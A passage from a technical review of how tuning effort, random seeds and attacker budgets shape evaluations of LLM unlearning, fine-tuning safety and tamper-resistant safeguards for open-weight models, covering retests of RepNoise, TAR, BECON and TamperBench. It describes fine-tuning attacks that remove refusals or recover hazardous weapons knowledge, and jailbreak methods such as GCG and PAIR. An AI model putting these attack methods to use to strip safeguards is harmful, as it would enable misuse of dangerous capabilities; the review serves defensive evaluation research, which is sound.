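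Dorna and colleagues left privacy out of the tuning because measuring it requires a model retrained without the forget set and comparable data that neither that model nor the unlearned one has seen. A developer would rarely have either, and one who had the retrained model would not need unlearning. The paper's scores range from 0 to 1 and include the retrained model as a reference.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | All three | Without privacy |
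|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 (calculated) |

SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO that does not use the original model as a reference, ranks first of the eight methods when all three scores count, and gradient difference ranks last. Without the privacy score, gradient difference ranks first and SimNPO sixth, even though the trained models are the same.

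The tuning score wrongly penalizes the retrained model, which is the ideal result because it never saw the forget set. That model's forgetting score is only 0.31 because it can still guess some answers or give them moderate probability. Its harmonic mean without privacy is 0.47, far below gradient difference's 0.87. Tuning to this score will therefore select a model that has forgotten too much over one that behaves as if it had never learned the material.

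Dorna and colleagues therefore tuned gradient difference in a way that encouraged excessive forgetting, which then lowered its privacy score. A gentler configuration might have ranked higher. Their results show that the choice of final score can change which model ranks first, even when the models are fixed. But they did not rerun the tuning search with privacy included, so how the methods would then have ranked is unknown. They acknowledge that the field has no agreed rule for which scores should guide tuning and which should be kept for the final test.

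### The cost of tuning every method

Searching hyperparameters separately for each method is practical for small models. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a one-billion-parameter model, one gradient-difference run took 10 minutes and one NPO run took 20. A full evaluation took under 3 minutes, and computing a single informative score took 3 seconds. Compute time rises quickly with model size. Seven NPO runs on an eight-billion-parameter model took 8.4 GPU-hours, so 27 trials at the same rate would take about 32 GPU-hours for one method on one dataset.

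Good configurations also transfer poorly. Yang and colleagues needed up to seven runs to find one and about six more after changing the model or dataset. They could not save time by watching the training loss, because it kept improving after the balance between forgetting and retention began to worsen. Published searches can be small and uneven. *Revisiting the Past* (2025), for example, considers 20 settings for NPO but 10 for gradient difference, counting each saved checkpoint as a setting.

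Yang and colleagues propose a search that trains only two unlearned models, normally at default settings with different seeds. It then averages their weights with those of the original model in different proportions and tests six to eight of these mixtures. Testing a mixture needs no training, so the search used 2.4 to 3.3 times less compute than repeated tuning, and in most tests it also found a better model.

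Mixing also changed some rankings. On the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, NPO beat gradient difference by 6.62 to 6.23 on a combined score for forgetting and retention after seven tuning runs each. With mixing, gradient difference won by 7.19 to 6.82. The equal budget of seven runs had not brought out either method's best performance. But mixing is still a search, and a paper that applied it only to its own method would create a new inequality in tuning effort. Mixing also saves less when testing is slow. On two datasets without a quick score, the saving fell from about 70% to about 60%.

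### Ordinary fine-tuning as a poorly tuned baseline

When a company fine-tunes a chat model on harmless data, the model often becomes more willing to answer harmful requests. Papers that propose defenses against this usually compare them with ordinary fine-tuning at default settings. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) reduced unsafe responses by adjusting only standard training settings, which suggests that this baseline is often too weak.

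In their main test, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat-7B on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions. They took their default settings from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, the earlier study that had found that fine-tuning damages safety. With these settings, the fine-tuned model gave unsafe responses to 15.96% of 520 harmful requests. They then varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data and the number of batches whose gradients are combined into one step. The best configuration lowered the rate to 4.62%, without safety data or a change to the training method. The model's instruction-following score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10, so the safety gain did not come from failing to learn.

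They attribute the effect to how far training moves the weights. When they added random noise to the original model's weights, it stopped refusing at a noise level that had only begun to make it less useful. Smaller and smoother steps can therefore teach a model new material while keeping its weights in the region where it still refuses.

How much the default settings harm safety depends on the dataset. On Alpaca, another instruction dataset, tuning reduced unsafe responses from 18.46% to 8.08% but made the model slightly less useful. On a third dataset, ORCA, fewer than 0.2% of responses were unsafe under the default settings, which left almost nothing for either tuning or a defense to improve.

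Kim and colleagues tested two dedicated methods to see how much such methods can add. The first, which they propose, keeps a running average of the weights during training, starting from the original model. The second, A-GEM, uses extra safety examples and blocks any training step that would raise the error on them. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses after fine-tuning on Dolly. AdvBench contains plain harmful requests, while WildJailbreak contains harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards.

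| Model and test | Default settings | Tuned settings | Weight averaging | A-GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B, AdvBench | 16.0 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, AdvBench | 63.5 | 13.3 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Phi-3, AdvBench | 49.0 | 18.3 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B, WildJailbreak | 57.5 | 48.9 | 37.3 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, WildJailbreak | 83.1 | 66.7 | 70.6 | 54.5 |
| Phi-3, WildJailbreak | 80.0 | 65.7 | 49.4 | 49.5 |

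On plain requests, tuning alone achieved 65% to 84% of the reduction that weight averaging did. On Llama, the two differed by 11 of the 520 requests, a gap small enough that a different seed might change it. But on Phi-3, the rate with averaging was one-twelfth of the rate with tuning alone.

Dedicated methods can improve on tuning more when requests are disguised. Tuning lowered the rate of unsafe responses to these requests by only 9 to 16 percentage points, and every model still responded unsafely to about half of the prompts or more. A-GEM did better than tuning on all three models, and weight averaging did better on two.

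Kim and colleagues searched for good settings for ordinary fine-tuning but ran weight averaging at the default learning rate and batch size. This imbalance favors the baseline, which is safer than favoring the defense. They did test different strengths of averaging. Unsafe responses ranged from 10.2% at the weakest strength to zero at the strongest, but the strongest setting also made the model much less useful.

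The tests may exaggerate what tuning achieved. The 4.62% comes from keyword matching, which counts a response as safe if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello!", so a harmful answer that calls something illegal would pass. But GPT-4o's harmfulness ratings also fell, from 1.59 to 1.34 on a scale from 1 to 5. The tuned models did 5 to 9 points worse on harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, so some of the apparent safety may be overrefusal. Weight averaging lost at most about 4 points on the same prompts.

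### Where careful settings may not be enough

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports less hopeful results for fine-tuning on harmless data. The researchers fine-tuned two models, each on Dolly and separately on Alpaca, with five seeds. Harmfulness rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset, even with LoRA and batches of 64, although Kim and colleagues had found that LoRA and larger batches both protect safety. The researchers tried only one learning rate, so a lower one might have helped, and their test counts a wider range of answers as harmful. The results were also noisy. With identical settings, one model's harmfulness after four passes through Dolly was 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

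The same researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, and its safety declined much less. This suggests that new content does more damage than training itself. If so, gentle settings should work best when a customer's data resemble what the model already knows, and may be harder to use when a task requires large changes to the weights. Kim and colleagues measured usefulness with general tests of instruction-following and factual accuracy, which would not show whether a model had failed to learn a specialized task.

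In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue from theory that fine-tuning has a limit beyond which further gains in capability reduce safety. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results, since default settings can fall well short of the best available trade-off. But the limit means that tuning will eventually stop helping.

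Deliberately harmful data are a harder case. Kim and colleagues came closest to testing this with ten examples that contain no harmful requests but train a model to see itself as absolutely obedient. Unsafe responses reached 45.8% with default settings and fell to zero with tuned settings. But with so few examples, the gentler settings may have barely changed the model.

Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals as a side effect, so a model can learn the intended task and still refuse harmful requests. But if the data consist of harmful questions with helpful answers, the task is to answer such questions, and settings that teach it well will also remove the refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reviews earlier work in which inexpensive LoRA training on harmful data reduced refusals of unsafe instructions from 100% to about 1%.

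A company that trains models for its customers could still use gentle fine-tuning settings to slow the damage, or add a defense such as *AsFT*, which restricts weight changes in directions that tend to harm safety. The company can do neither once an attacker has downloaded the weights.

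## Open-weight safeguards retested with repeated and better-tuned attacks

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor requests, filter answers or control how others fine-tune the model. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves, which is what tamper-resistant safeguards aim to provide. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls a safeguard durable if changing the weights cannot remove it, or if removing it this way is much harder than usual. Ordinary safety training does not meet this standard because a few steps of fine-tuning can undo it.

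According to a 2025 review cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers on open-weight safeguards often report that their defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while outside testers find that the best ones withstand several hundred. Retests of RepNoise and TAR, two defenses from 2024, show how much the result can depend on how researchers run the attack.

### What RepNoise and TAR do

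RepNoise, short for representation noising, comes from Rosati and colleagues. It tries to remove the information that a model needs to answer harmful questions. Training minimizes

L(retain) − α · L(harmful) + β · N

The first two terms are the same as in gradient difference, with harmful answers as the forget set. N measures how far the model's internal activations at every layer are from random noise on harmful examples, and α and β weight the terms. Rosati and colleagues reported that a RepNoise version of the chat model Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

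TAR, or tamper attack resistance, comes from Tamirisa and colleagues and has two stages. The first pushes the model's activations on hazardous text toward random directions, much as RepNoise does. The second simulates attackers during training. It runs a fine-tuning attack on the model, then adjusts the original weights to lower

α · (average of T after a simulated attack) + β · L(retain)

where T is low if the attacked model is still unsure how hazardous text continues. An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of every weight through every step of the attack, so TAR uses an approximation that treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights. Its main purpose is to withhold knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The test for this is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options each, on which a model that guesses scores about 25%.

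The TAR and RepNoise teams both looked for weaknesses in their own defenses. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 28 attack variants and reported that two, both of the same type, largely broke it. The RepNoise paper's appendix reports that the defense is sensitive to the random seed and to a stronger attack. Qi and colleagues chose to retest these two defenses because both papers define a threat model and state what would count as failure.

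The headline result for TAR was the mean over all 28 attacks, which gives little weight to the two that succeeded. If 26 attacks left a model's accuracy on hazardous questions at 25% and the other two raised it to 65%, the mean would be 27.9%. That would look like near-complete protection, even though an attacker needs only one attack that works. The attacks were also less varied than their number suggests, since 20 of the 28 in the biosecurity test fine-tuned the model on the same dataset with different hyperparameters.

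### The same attack run five times

Qi and colleagues first repeated the RepNoise test using the model that Rosati and colleagues had released, along with the original code, data, attack settings and scoring. Their only change was to shuffle the attacker's training examples. The original code had shuffling turned off and always picked the model's most likely next word, so the test gave the same result every time. This made the result look stable, although the test had measured the effect of only one ordering of the examples.

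Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with shuffling on, using a different seed each time. The published results fell within the range of the five runs, so the original report was accurate. But at two of the three attack settings, the most harmful of the five resulting models was almost as harmful as a Llama-2-7B-Chat model that had undergone the same attack without RepNoise.

The results for TAR were similar. Tamirisa and colleagues had turned shuffling on, but Qi and colleagues found that a software component could undo it. They fixed this before running three of the original attacks five times each. The table gives accuracy on the biosecurity part of WMDP, where the model scored about 71% before TAR was applied and about 25% afterward.

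| Attack | Accuracy reported originally | Best of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| First | About 25% | Above 60% |
| Second | About 45% | Above 60% |
| Third | About 25% | Above 60% |

The differences among the five runs are due to chance, since no attack setting changed. They still count against the defense, because an attacker can keep the weights from the best run, even if a fresh run would probably score lower. The biosecurity test has 1,273 questions, so sampling error at 60% accuracy is about 1.4 points, far too small to explain a rise from 25%.

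A single test run would usually miss an attack that works 30% of the time, but an attacker who made five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. So a defense that only makes an attack unreliable forces the attacker to try more times but doesn't prevent the attack.

### Changes to the software, the settings and the prompt

Next, Qi and colleagues kept the attack settings but replaced each group's own training code with a widely used public program. The attacks became more reliable against both defenses, and the model defended with RepNoise now became as harmful as the undefended one. Qi and colleagues found an error in how the original RepNoise code computed the attacker's training loss, which may partly explain the change, but the two programs also differed in other ways. Replacing the software corrects how the attack is implemented, which is different from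 tuning or chance variation, although it can affect the defense's score in the same way as better tuning.

They also found that 75.3% of the questions in the RepNoise test set had appeared in the data used to train the defense and to attack it. This overlap could have distorted the results in either direction, so they repeated the test with separate data. The defended and undefended models again did not differ significantly.

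The clearest example of tuning is a new attack configuration for TAR, which differed only slightly from one in the original paper. Across repeated runs, the original configuration sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The new one succeeded consistently with about the same amount of compute, and its typical result was as good as the original's best.

Qi and colleagues found this configuration by studying how TAR worked rather than through a large search. When the original attacks failed, the attacker's training had become unstable at the start, so TAR seemed to depend on a mismatch between the defended model and the attack's usual settings. As with PiSSA and LoRA, a different starting point may need different training settings. The new configuration is also a simple adaptive attack, because they designed it with knowledge of the defense.

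Changing the prompt template can also change a model's score, even though the weights stay the same. The standard WMDP test gives the model a bare question and records the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. The first released version of TAR scored 24% on this test. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had GPT-4o or human readers extract the answers from its full replies, accuracy rose above 45%. The model had kept much of the knowledge, but the original test did not detect it.

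Changing the prompt template in Qi and colleagues' test changes the measurement, so it counts as neither chance nor tuning of the attack. That classification depends on how researchers set up the attack search, though. Hossain and colleagues let their search vary the prompt template as a hyperparameter, so the same choice counts as tuning there.

Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, independently found that biology material had contaminated the data meant to preserve TAR's ordinary abilities, and released a corrected model. Its accuracy stayed near 25% with either template. Qi and colleagues used the corrected model for the repeated attacks described above, at the developers' request, so the contamination does not explain those results.

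The corrected model had serious side effects. It often gave nonsensical answers to harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?" Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model, and its success rate on programming problems fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. It also answered more harmful requests of other kinds, with the share rising from 4.3% to 18.8% on one test.

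Finally, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both defended models on data that did not contain the information the defenses were supposed to remove, but much of the blocked behavior still returned. Both defenses had apparently made the information harder to reach without erasing it, as RMU did on GEMMU.

### One seed that reverses a ranking

Seeds can also change which of two defenses looks better. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, compare RepNoise and TAR with BECON, a defense of their own. BECON tries to slow an attacker's training in two ways. One is to flatten the error surface around the released weights. If an attacker takes a small step of length ρ in the best direction, the error on harmful examples falls by about

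ρ · ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the size of the gradient, so a small gradient means slow progress. The other is to make the curvature very uneven. The steepest direction then limits the learning rate, and the attacker moves slowly along the flatter ones.

Nguyen and colleagues used one seed for most of their tests on open-weight models to save compute. They then reran RepNoise and BECON with three seeds at two attack settings where RepNoise had done better. The score is the percentage of harmful prompts that received a harmful answer after the attack.

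| Seed | RepNoise, setting A | BECON, setting A | RepNoise, setting B | BECON, setting B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15.74 | 27.47 | 9.63 | 34.33 |
| Second | 44.35 | 24.61 | 46.21 | 33.05 |
| Third | 36.91 | 24.57 | 42.20 | 32.90 |
| Mean | 32.33 | 25.55 | 32.68 | 33.43 |

In setting A, RepNoise leads by almost 12 points on the first seed, but BECON leads by almost 7 on the mean across seeds. A paper that used only the first seed would have reversed this ranking, even with perfectly tuned methods. In setting B, RepNoise's lead shrinks from 25 points on the first seed to less than a point on the mean.

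Three seeds are still too few to establish BECON's lead in setting A. The standard deviation across seeds is 14.84 for RepNoise and 1.66 for BECON, so the standard error of the difference between the means is

√(14.84²/3 + 1.66²/3) ≈ 8.6

which is larger than the 6.8-point difference itself. If the true difference and spread were as measured, it would take about 20 seeds for each defense to make the difference twice its standard error.

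Nguyen and colleagues reran these two settings because RepNoise had done well there on the first seed, so including that seed probably lowers RepNoise's mean score, in its favor. On the two fresh seeds alone, BECON leads by 16 points in setting A and 11 in setting B. Across all 11 attack settings, however, the choice of reruns favors BECON. RepNoise had the lower score in four settings in the single-seed comparison, and the reruns cover the two where its lead was largest. They cover none of the seven where BECON was ahead, where new seeds might have shrunk some of BECON's leads.

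Means may not be the right basis for ranking the two defenses, because an attacker can try several seeds and keep the best result. The highest score in setting A is 44.35 for RepNoise and 27.47 for BECON. In setting B, it is 46.21 for RepNoise and 34.33 for BECON, so BECON looks clearly better there if the attacker has three attempts, although the means are almost equal.

Nguyen and colleagues developed BECON themselves, so their comparison has the usual risk of unequal tuning. They list one configuration for each rival defense. They also reused BECON's configuration from their tests of fine-tuning services, so they did not tune it for downloadable models. They used separate data for training the defenses, attacking them and testing the results, avoiding the overlap that Qi and colleagues had pointed out in the RepNoise data.

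Against the strongest attacks, which used the longest training time and highest learning rate tested, all three defenses scored between 52% and 57%, so their ranking hardly matters. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

### A separate attack search for every model

Qi and colleagues tested a few attacks on two defenses. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test many more models with a systematic search. They ran nine attacks on 21 downloadable models. Most of the models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defenses already applied. For these five, the team used weights released by the defenses' inventors, so the results don't depend on whether a reimplementation was faithful.

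The team tuned eight of the nine attacks on each of the 21 models, using 40-trial searches that chose later configurations based on earlier results, for a total of 6,720 trials. The ninth attack changes the model's internal states instead of its weights. One run of it took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack, so the team used a single published configuration instead of a search. This attack was one of the least effective against models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but without tuning, its low scores are weak evidence of how much damage it could do after a proper search.

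The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model answers a harmful request and how specific and convincing the answer is. The 10% limit on lost capability applied to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

All 21 models had worst-case harm scores above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.90. The same attack did the most damage in 14 of the 21 models, but several other attacks were nearly as effective on average. Models with 32 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.93 in smaller searches of 30 trials, so larger models were not noticeably safer.

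The defended models did little better than the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose worst-case harm score was 0.88. CRL, a defense that groups the model's internal representations of harmful requests together, scored 0.87. CRL protected more against accidental damage from fine-tuning on harmless data, after which the average harm score was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it.

TAR reduced the worst-case score by 0.12, the clearest improvement among the five. Part of this reduction reflects the TAR model being weaker before any attack. It scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, or 24% when Hossain and colleagues also accepted answers in the wrong format, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. The limit on lost capability doesn't correct for this, because it compares each attacked model with the same model before the attack. But TAR also preserved some refusals. After malicious attacks, the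 TAR model's average refusal rate was 38%, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

TamperBench is an imperfect test of TAR because it measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, while TAR's main purpose is to withhold weapons knowledge. According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's inventors reported only a marginal effect on refusals. A low TamperBench score is therefore weaker evidence against TAR than the recovered WMDP accuracy.

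Each reported harm score is the best of many trials, so selection based on the test prompts and automated grading may have inflated it slightly. This is unlikely to change the main result, because the scores are high for every model and for several different attacks, and an attacker would also keep the best model found.

### Defenses at default settings

Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defenses themselves, mostly at default settings. They applied each one to three models with 8 billion parameters and attacked the resulting 21 defended models with the same searches. One of the defenses, Booster, trains a model so that a single step of harmful fine-tuning gives the attacker little progress, much like the flattening part of BECON. With Booster, CRL and two other defenses, the average harm score after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended score on two of the models. TAR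 lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Some of these failures may reflect poor settings. Two defenses cut the MMLU-Pro scores of both Llama models from around 40% to below 10%. Ordinary training on the same data as one of them, CTRL, caused similar damage, and Hossain and colleagues suggest that CTRL's hyperparameters or data may need adjustment. They had already cut CTRL's training from 50 passes through the data to five because 50 made the model forget too much. For another defense, SDD, they raised the learning rate to 40 times the published value after finding that the published rate had little effect.

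Published settings may not suit a new model, but changing them by hand makes the result depend on which defenses the testers chose to repair and how long they spent on each. The team checked its versions of the defenses against earlier results where possible. Its version of RSN-Tune showed no benefit, but neither did the original code when the team tested it, so an error in the new version is a less likely explanation.

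### Tuned defenses against a weak and a strong attack

Hossain and colleagues tuned two of the defenses, Booster and a simplified version of TAR, to find out how much the default settings had limited their performance. They used the weakened attack described earlier because several of the defenses were designed for weaker attackers.

The test had three stages for each model. First, the team ran a 40-trial search for the strongest configuration of the weakened attack on the undefended model. Next, they ran a 30-trial search for the defense hyperparameters that minimized harm from that one configuration. Finally, they searched again for the best weak and strong attacks on the defended model. The last stage is essential because the attacker's best settings may depend on the defense's settings.

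The table gives the three improvements that Hossain and colleagues single out, along with the results for the strong attack.

| Defense and model | Weakened attack, before tuning | Weakened attack, after tuning | Strong attack, before or after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.82 or higher |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.82 or higher |
| Simplified TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.82 or higher |

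Tuning made Booster highly effective against the weakened attack on Qwen3-8B. Someone who had tested only the default settings would have concluded that the defense protected poorly against this attack, when most of the problem was the hyperparameters. Independent retests can therefore underestimate a defense because of poor tuning, just as papers proposing new defenses can underestimate rival ones. Independent testers have no stake in the result, but they also lack the inventors' experience with the method.

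Tuning usually improved the defenses on both harm and capability. In five of the six combinations of defense and model, it reduced the loss of capability, even though the search selected only for lower harm. For Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the drop in MMLU-Pro score shrank from 14 points to 8. The lower harm scores therefore didn't generally come from making the models less capable.

Against the strong attack, every version of both defenses scored 0.82 or higher. Under-tuning explains much of Booster's poor result against a weak attacker on one model, but tuning against that attacker did not produce a defense that withstood a strong one. Which result matters more depends partly on whether an evaluation should cap the attacker's effort.

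The experiment doesn't rule out that some configuration could resist the strong attack, because the search scored defenses only against a brief attack with little harmful data. The best configuration against that attack may not be the best against a longer one with more harmful data. The search was also small, with 30 trials to cover 12 hyperparameters for Booster and nine for the simplified TAR, so it probably missed some good combinations.

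The results for the simplified TAR also don't show how well the original would do after tuning. The original simulates attacks of 64 training steps during its own training, while the simplified version simulates attacks of only one step. Hossain and colleagues ran the original at default settings and did not include it in the defense search.

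## How much effort the attacker should be given

On one model, tuning made the Booster defense highly effective against a weak attack but not against a strong one, so how well it appears to work depends on how hard the attacker tries. Researchers who compare defenses want each one to face the same amount of attack tuning. But a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the strongest attacker could do, and an attacker has no reason to stop at the 60 trials the defender used.

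These two aims can lead to opposite rankings. Write the result of a test as

measured attack success rate = worst-case rate − shortfall

where the shortfall is the distance between the testers' best attack and the best possible one. Suppose the worst-case rate is 80% for defense A and 60% for defense B. Good attack settings are rare for A, so a 40-trial search has a shortfall of 50 points for A and only 10 for B. The measured rates are then 30% and 50%. A is the better defense if attackers give up after 40 trials and the worse one if they keep going.

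### The case for an unlimited attacker

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defenses from leading machine learning conferences, all meant to stop small changes to an input from fooling a classifier. Almost all the original papers had used adaptive attacks, which hardly any defense paper did in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13. A common mistake in the original papers was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense without changing it to suit the new one.

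Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that people must tailor them to each defense. Their own attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools, so the original evaluators had not lacked compute or technique. Many attacks search for the input that maximizes a numerical objective, which serves as a proxy for success. Tramèr and colleagues found objectives that were such poor proxies that an attack could fail even if it found the maximum. Running such an attack for 50 more trials would not help, and a protocol that gave every defense the same 50 trials would be uninformative for all of them.

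In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned and scaled up attacks on twelve defenses. Most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Some of the searches were automated and general-purpose, which weakens the claim that automation can't work, but the researchers still chose an attack for each defense by judging which was most likely to succeed.

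Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on the attacker's compute because they wanted to know whether a defense works, rather than how hard it is to break. Security researchers traditionally assume the attacker knows the system's design and has ample computing power. A defense may still rely on the amount of computation needed to break it if that is more than current technology can deliver, as with good encryption. Nasr and colleagues do not extend this to a defense that a cluster of GPUs could break in 24 hours.

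*One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 defenses against fine-tuning attacks and found that their evaluations largely used an attacker who did not adjust to the defense.

### Safes and other claims with a stated budget

Buyers find safe ratings useful even though no safe resists unlimited effort. A class TL-15 safe must withstand 15 minutes of work by experts with common hand and power tools. UL Solutions' *Residential Security Container Standard Revised* (2017) describes three levels for home gun safes. At level one, one technician attacks the safe for five minutes with tools such as drills and hammers. At level two, two technicians have ten minutes and stronger tools to cut a six-square-inch opening. Level three also lasts ten minutes, but the tools are more aggressive and the safe fails if the opening reaches two square inches.

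These ratings limit how long an attack can take, but not how much effort testers put into finding the best one. A TL-15 test counts only the time when tools are on the safe, and testers can repeat the attack until they have tried every promising approach. An equivalent test of a downloadable model would limit each attack to, say, 64 training steps, as Hossain and colleagues did in their weakened attack, but let testers try as many configurations within that limit as they can. Otherwise, the rating would partly reflect the testers' lack of effort.

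In computer security, a system's work factor is the computing effort needed to break it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) make the best case for applying this idea to language models in *Risk Under Pressure*. If one model complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and another on the tenth, a test that allows ten attempts gives both an attack success rate of 100%, even though the second took ten times the effort. They instead plot the success rate against the attacker's cumulative compute. They think defenders should aim to make attacks require too much compute for realistic attackers, rather than to achieve perfect robustness.

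Their results also show why a single attack can't establish a work factor. The table gives the average compute per request, in trillions of operations, at which each attack first succeeded on half the requests. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the prompt.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Stock templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

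Under GCG, the larger model appears to take 20 times as much compute to break as the smaller one. With stock templates, it takes only 2.8 times as much, and an attacker who wants to save compute would use the templates. A measured work factor is therefore an upper bound on the true one, since someone may find an attack that needs less compute. Similarly, a measured attack success rate is a lower bound on the true rate.

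The budgets were also small. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG for at most ten steps with 128 candidate prompts each, for a total of 1,280 candidates, or 0.5% of the default number. Within that budget, GCG never reached a 50% success rate on two of the nine models they attacked directly. A complete GCG run took 3 to 10 GPU-hours for 200 requests, or roughly one to three minutes per request. Withstanding an attack with that little compute would fall far short of what Nasr and colleagues would count as secure.

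Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that the evaluations exposed by Nasr and colleagues were misleading because researchers accounted for costs incompletely, treating all queries as equally expensive. Better accounting would help readers estimate what a successful attack costs. It would not have corrected the near-zero attack success rates originally reported, because a cost curve covers only attacks that someone has run.

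A claim that a defense withstands attacks up to a stated budget therefore needs a serious search behind it. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) distinguishes strong resistance, which it says researchers would have to show theoretically, from weak resistance, which holds only up to some amount of training. To demonstrate weak resistance, researchers must find the number of training steps at which the defense fails and show that it holds up to that point across many training methods and hyperparameters. The claim that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning is a claim of weak resistance, and Nguyen and colleagues supported it by varying the attacker's learning rate and training time.

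### When a budget corresponds to a real limit

Rating a safe to withstand fifteen minutes of attack is meaningful because a guard or the police may arrive in that time. Someone attacking a model through a company's website faces a similar limit, since repeated harmful requests can lead to a warning or a suspended account. But nobody interrupts an attacker who has downloaded the weights. Unlike a burglar, who must open each safe separately, that attacker can also publish the altered model for many others to use.

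A rating also covers only certain routes of attack. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) has testers attack a TL-15 safe only at the door and front face. Safes tested on the door and body have a separate class, TL-15X6. US government class 5-V vault doors are rated for 20 hours of work against surreptitious entry, 30 minutes against covert entry and 10 minutes against forced entry.

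The computer-security researcher Matt Blaze thinks people in his field can learn much from the metrics used for safes. But in his afterword to the textbook *Applied Cryptography*, he warns against treating a cipher's work factor as a measure of a whole system's security, because attackers can exploit software bugs or blackmail the people who hold the keys.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) make one of the strongest claims of resistance to a stated amount of fine-tuning. They removed text about hazardous biology from the training data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, about 300 million tokens.

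They tabulated the largest fine-tuning attack in each of 11 studies, including their own, that tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge. The maximum ranged from 8 to 10,000 steps and from 2 to 80,000 different examples. The table below shows five of the studies. Its last column, calculated for this report, is the number of examples processed, counting repeats. This number may be too high where a study's longest run and largest batch came from different experiments.

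| Study | Different examples | Batch size | Steps | Steps × batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study with the fewest steps | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues (TAR) | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| Study with the second most steps | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

Comparisons of attacker effort depend heavily on whether it is measured in training steps or in examples. O'Brien and colleagues ran 20 times as many steps as TAR's developers but processed only 2.5 times as many examples. The study with 3,000 steps processed less than a twentieth as many examples as TAR's developers did in 500 steps. The table also shows how much training each study ran, not how much an attack needed. Surviving 8 steps of attack is almost no evidence that a defense works, although an attack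 that succeeds within 8 steps is strong evidence against it.

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that 10,000 steps is a lot in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They suggest data may be harder to get than compute. The WMDP datasets and tests, which are fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to make. If they are right, limiting the attacker's examples of expert text would be more realistic than limiting the number of steps.

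A long attack isn't necessarily well tuned. O'Brien and colleagues say they did their best to tune their attacks, but for the main fine-tuning attack they report only one learning rate, one batch size and four runs. Like the TL-15 rating, the claim also covers only one route of attack. The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied along with the question, and no defense in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with information supplied this way.

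### Equal numbers of calls to the target

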